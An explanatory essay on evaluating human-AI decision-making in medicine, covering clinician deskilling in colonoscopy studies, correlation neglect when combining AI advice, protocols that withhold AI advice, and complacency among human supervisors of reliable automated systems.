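The worry about dependence is much older than current AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Operators keep the tasks that the designers couldn't automate and also have to monitor the machine, which is exhausting. They no longer practise the routine work, yet they have to take over in rare emergencies. Bainbridge concluded that they need more training than before.

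Decision support leaves more of the work to people, but they may still lose practice. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced the software and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

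This is a large drop for three months, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI. The patients may also have changed. If doctors used the software mainly for patients who were likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. Doctors may also have looked less carefully when they knew the software was off, without having lost any ability.

A later study in Norway found no clear loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

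| | Before | With the AI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their later rate was almost the same as at the start, although the unadjusted rate of 36.3% was better. The experienced doctors showed no significant change in either period.

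But the Norwegian study can't rule out a loss of skill. The interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. The Polish result is more relevant to a hospital whose software breaks down for a day, and the Norwegian result to one deciding whether to stop using it. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, but doctors may improve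 for other reasons over such a long period.

Even a real loss wouldn't settle whether to use the AI. In the randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, the smaller of two gains was about 9 percentage points. If the AI raises detection by 9 points when doctors use it and lowers it by 6 when they don't, a hospital will detect adenomas in more patients overall as long as it uses the AI in over 40% of colonoscopies. But the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI, so for doctors like them no gain would offset any loss. It is also unclear how much the extra detection benefits patients. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026) points to large studies, such as the continuing ACCEPT study, to show whether it reduces cancer cases and deaths.

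### When the model changes

The four effects are defined for an AI that stays the same. If the developer updates it halfway through a trial, doctors who have used it from the start will bring habits from the old version to one they don't yet know. Their later results won't measure the effect of either long experience or first use. If a product changes every three months, no doctor can have a year's experience with one version. Language models are an even harder case because some also adapt to each user.

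An evaluation of a human-AI system therefore stops being valid when an update changes the AI's errors, as the experiment with Marvin showed on a small scale. Changes in the world can also invalidate it, even without an update. Meyer gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu cases from internet searches quite well at first but later greatly overestimated them.

Individual doctors may not notice that an AI performs badly, because they see its output for one patient at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before an independent study, described by Sánchez, found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. The institution has to monitor the AI's performance, since only it has the results for all the patients.

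Some findings still hold after the AI is updated. For example, if the specialists have no free appointments, any version that increases referrals will lengthen the waiting list.

### The price of a wider and longer evaluation

One argument for testing only the human-AI pair is that wider evaluations cost far more and reveal far less about what caused the results. Sánchez describes a trial at four stroke centres in which software that detected blocked arteries, combined with a secure messaging system, brought treatment forward by about 11 minutes. The trial couldn't separate the software's effect from the messaging system's, and it was too small to show whether patients recovered better. Comparisons between institutions are harder still, because two hospitals also differ in their staff, patients and funding. Wider evaluations can also reveal problems that a developer can't fix, such as a shortage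 of specialists, as well as ones it can, such as a confusing screen.

Longer trials may also need many doctors. In simulations where doctors gradually came to agree more with the AI, the stepped double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only above a certain number of doctors. That number was about 175 when long use raised agreement by 20 percentage points, and about 3,678 when it raised agreement by 5. Few hospitals could run even the smaller trial alone. A simpler trial, in which some doctors always have the AI and others never do, measures the global effect more efficiently, but it can't separate habituation from the immediate effect or measure loss of skill.

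These are strong reasons not to evaluate everything at the widest boundary. But a hospital can act on a result without knowing its exact cause. If the software and the messaging system together are worth their price, the hospital can buy both. A precise result for the human-AI pair alone can lead to the wrong decision, as it would at the clinic with too few specialists.

The evaluation should therefore include whatever the decision is likely to change. A clinic choosing between two screens that lead to the same number of referrals can test only the doctor and the AI. If it is deciding whether to introduce an AI that increases referrals, it has to include the specialists too. If it could spend the money on more appointments instead, it should compare the two options. The trial should run until the doctors' habits have settled. After that, random checks of the doctors' unaided diagnoses can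 show whether the doctors have lost skill and whether the AI has become less accurate.

Looking beyond the pair doesn't always require a large trial. The clinic could have found its problem by asking the specialists how many free appointments they had.

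## Whether to assist, withhold advice or automate

A hospital that evaluates its whole workflow may find that doctors alone or the AI alone make the best decisions, but only if it includes both options in the comparison.

Amin and colleagues model when each option is best. They start from their formula for the benefit of assistance, which is the marginal value of the AI's information minus a behavioural penalty. They assume that the penalty comes from correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it isn't.

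### Counting the same clue twice

Suppose someone has ten equally informative clues for estimating a quantity, and her general knowledge of such cases is worth another ten. If the average squared error is 1,000 divided by the total number of clues, hers is 1,000/20, or 50. An AI with the same general knowledge and 12 clues has an error of 1,000/22, or about 45.5.

If the AI shares eight of its clues with her, the two have only 14 different clues between them. A person with correlation neglect combines the two estimates as if there were 22, so the eight shared clues get too much weight. Her error with the AI's help is 46.9, which is lower than her own 50 but higher than the AI's 45.5. If she allowed for the overlap, she could reduce her error to 43.75, an improvement of 6.25 points over working alone. Double counting loses half of that improvement.

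Amin and colleagues define the *overlap*, λ, as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. With correlation neglect, the assisted person's loss is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The three τ terms are the precision of the general knowledge, the person's clues and the AI's clues. In the example, each clue adds 0.001. The first part of the formula is the loss if all the clues were different, and the second is the loss added by overlap. The table applies the formula to AIs of different strengths. Without an AI, the person's error is always 50.

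| Overlap | AI's clues | Person with the AI | AI alone | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 6 | 44.4 | 62.5 | Person with the AI |
| One third | 24 | 31.0 | 29.4 | AI alone |
| Two thirds | 3 | 51.0 | 76.9 | Person alone |
| Two thirds | 9 | 48.8 | 52.6 | Person with the AI |
| Two thirds | 12 | 46.9 | 45.5 | AI alone |
| Five sixths | 6 | 53.3 | 62.5 | Person alone |
| Five sixths | 12 | 50.8 | 45.5 | AI alone |

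When the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps. The person and the AI do best together until the AI is strong enough to do better alone, which happens at 20 clues if the overlap is one third.

With intermediate overlap, a weak AI's advice does harm, because it adds little new information and the person counts the shared information twice. If the overlap is two thirds, the person should work alone when the AI has fewer than about 6.7 clues, use its advice when it has between about 6.7 and 11.1, and let it decide alone when it has more. A hospital that rightly rejects a weak AI should therefore test a stronger one later.

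With high overlap, assistance is never the best option. The person should decide alone until the AI is as well informed as she is, and then the AI should take over. High overlap begins at

½ + τ_H / 2(τ₀ + τ_H),

which is three quarters in this example. The limit is higher for people with more information of their own.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the best option as AI improves, but only if people keep making the same mistake. Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone, but might not do better. In the last row of the table, the AI has all ten of the person's clues and two more, so combining the sources perfectly would only match the AI's score.

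People's use of AI changes with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year only 12%. The drop could reflect learning or complacency. Patients' death rates did not change.

The model also simplifies real work by assuming that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, which might not be true if the AI gains access to a new kind of test. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in practice to later research. Until then, a hospital can use the model to decide what to test, but not to choose an option without testing.

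### Radiologists who did no better with a good AI

The best evidence for this kind of mistake comes from an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included vital signs and laboratory results, which the AI did not have. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

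The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their answers moved towards those predictions. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, so they had useful information that the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

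Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen in the X-ray themselves. The first error alone can't make advice harmful, because a radiologist who moves too little towards a better answer still improves, but the second can push them past the right answer. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore correct only the first error.

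The researchers then calculated who should diagnose each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. Most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. If radiologists could learn to combine the information correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI. The AI was a 2019 model, so the right division of cases would probably differ with a newer one.

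Sorting cases this way may bring only a modest gain. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) used data from 159 of these radiologists to choose between the same three options for each case. When radiologists' time was counted as free, this raised the diagnostic score by 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with using the best single option for every case. As the cost of their time rose, the method eventually gave every case to the AI.

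*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people again gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. According to an earlier version (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), the best policy lets the AI decide when it is confident and sends uncertain cases to people along with its prediction, although showing them the prediction added almost nothing.

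In the two experiments, showing people an uncertain prediction did little to help the fact-checkers but made the radiologists perform worse, so a hospital should test the effect on its own staff.

### Using the AI without showing its advice

An AI can contribute to a decision without advising anyone. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared five protocols in four medical studies. In one protocol, a clinician makes a diagnosis without seeing the AI's. If the two diagnoses match, that is the final answer. If they differ, a second clinician decides, also without seeing the AI's. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

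| Protocol | Knee MRI | Heart traces (ECG) | Spinal X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 76 | 54 | 79 | 77 |
| AI alone | 80 | 70 | 78 | 82 |
| Clinician sees the AI's advice immediately | 84 | 82 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Clinician decides first, then sees the advice | 77 | 66 | 88 | 80 |
| Second clinician settles disagreements | 87 | 63 | 89 | 85 |

The protocol with a second clinician had the highest score in three studies, though its lead in the X-ray study was not statistically significant. The MRI result is close to what a simple calculation gives. If a clinician is right in 76% of cases, the AI is right in 80%, and their errors are independent, then both are right in about 61% of cases and they disagree in about 34%. A second clinician who is right in 76% of those disagreements adds 26 percentage points, for a total of 87%.

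The poor result for heart traces follows from the same arithmetic. Clinicians reading them were right only 54% of the time, so asking another clinician to settle disagreements was worse than following the AI.

These results don't prove that hiding the AI's advice is better than showing it. The protocol also added a second clinician, who might have improved the other protocols too. Cabitza and colleagues simulated the protocol by combining answers that clinicians had given separately. In real use, the first clinician might take less care, knowing that a colleague will settle any disagreement with the AI. The extra work is limited, however, because the first clinician and the AI agreed in 68% of cases in the MRI study, so only the other 32% would need a second clinician.

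The studies are also evidence against always making people decide before they see the advice. That protocol scored below the AI alone in three of the four studies. Where the researchers also tested showing the advice immediately, deciding first did worse by 7 and 16 percentage points. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that doctors who used an AI while working out a diagnosis did about as well as those who consulted it afterwards, and sometimes better. In Green and Chen's experiment, however, people who predicted first did better. An institution may still want first opinions as a record of what its staff would decide alone, but it can't assume that collecting them will improve decisions.

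### Reasons to keep a person at some cost in accuracy

Even if the AI alone makes the fewest errors, an institution may have good reasons to keep a person involved. For example, people may recognise unusual cases in which the AI would make a disastrous error. Suppose that in 10,000 cases the AI alone makes 300 ordinary errors and two disastrous ones, while a person using the AI makes 315 ordinary errors and no disastrous ones. The AI alone is more accurate, but the person is worth keeping if a disastrous error is more than 7.5 times as bad as an ordinary one. A small trial would probably contain no disastrous errors, so the AI alone would look better.

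The institution may also need someone to hear appeals and answer for its decisions.

Some objections to automation would remain even if the AI made no errors. *Why worry about decision-making by machine?* separates concerns about how a system reaches its decisions from concerns about the decisions themselves. Better accuracy mainly addresses the second kind. *Justice by Algorithm* raises a concern of the first kind, arguing that a criminal sentence expresses condemnation and that algorithms threaten the value of this act even when they only advise. The paper therefore calls for strict limits on sentencing algorithms even if they become as capable as people.

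That argument applies to few other decisions. Reading a chest X-ray doesn't condemn anyone, so a hospital would need a different reason to keep its radiologists. Appeals and accountability don't always require a person to make the first decision either. A bank could let software approve or reject loans, have staff reconsider any rejection that an applicant disputes, and make a named manager responsible for the whole process.

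### When a supervisor is no safeguard

Human review protects nobody if the reviewer approves whatever the AI recommends. The *control problem* is the tendency of people who supervise a reliable automated system to become complacent and rely on it too much. This problem gets worse as the system improves. If an AI is wrong once in 200 cases and a doctor reviews 20 cases a day, she will see one error every two working weeks on average. To find it, she has to check all 200 cases equally carefully, even though checking almost always turns out to be unnecessary.

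Research on pilots and other operators suggests that good intentions are not enough to prevent complacency about automation. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and extended practice did not remove it. Adding a second supervisor may not help much either, because people tend to make less effort when they share a task.

The most dangerous system may be one that is usually right but still makes serious mistakes. People stay alert when a tool is obviously unreliable, and their complacency does little harm if the tool is almost perfect. A strict rule for high-stakes work is therefore to rely on a tool only if it is significantly better than a competent person at that part of the job. A weaker tool can still be useful if it uses information that people lack and its faults are obvious enough to keep them alert.

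Another solution is to divide the work so that nobody has to watch the AI. In 2018, New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which accepts about 96% of some 2 million injury claims a year, planned a system that would approve simple claims automatically and send the rest to staff, who could concentrate on the difficult cases. Because the system could not reject claims, a wrong approval would cost the scheme money, but the software would not refuse any injured person help.

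Some evidence suggests that supervision can improve. In a study by Skitka and colleagues (2000), people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Another idea, which needs more testing, is that an institution could plant wrong recommendations in ordinary work to keep staff alert. It would have to correct any that staff missed before anyone acted on them.

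The control problem is a strong reason to test supervisors before counting them as a safeguard, but it doesn't follow that the AI should decide alone. If supervisors miss the AI's serious errors, removing the supervisors won't prevent those errors. The institution may do better to withhold the AI or limit it to easier cases.

### Evidence that would decide between the options

To choose between these options, a clinic should divide its results for each of them by something it can observe before the decision, such as the AI's confidence. Here is an invented example:

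| AI's confidence | Cases | Person alone right | Person with the AI right | AI alone right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 450 | 540 | 570 |
| Medium | 250 | 160 | 175 | 160 |
| Low | 150 | 115 | 100 | 85 |
| Total | 1,000 | 725 | 815 | 815 |

The person can add to what the AI achieves, although the totals don't show it. The clinic gets 860 decisions right (570 + 175 + 115) if it lets the AI decide the high-confidence cases, shows its advice in the medium ones and withholds it in the low ones. The person then reviews only 400 cases instead of 1,000. If the law requires a person to decide every case, the clinic can still get 830 right by withholding the advice only when the AI's confidence is low.

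The clinic should check this division on enough new cases of each kind, because an option can come out best in its row partly by luck. To have an 80% chance of confirming that advice does harm when the AI's confidence is low, the clinic would need more than 300 low-confidence cases with the advice and as many without it. Only 15% of cases are low-confidence, so it would have to collect about 4,200 cases in all.

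The results can also change once the clinic divides the work. People who see only difficult cases lose practice on the easy ones, and when a case reaches them without advice, they may guess that the AI's confidence was low. The clinic should therefore test the new arrangement as a whole and plant errors wherever it relies on a person to catch the AI's mistakes.

If a clinic keeps doctors in the decision mainly to catch rare disasters, its ordinary records may contain too few disasters to show whether the doctors catch them. The clinic can collect known disasters from other hospitals, mix them with routine cases and measure how many its doctors catch when they see the AI's advice. If they catch almost none, the clinic needs a different safeguard.
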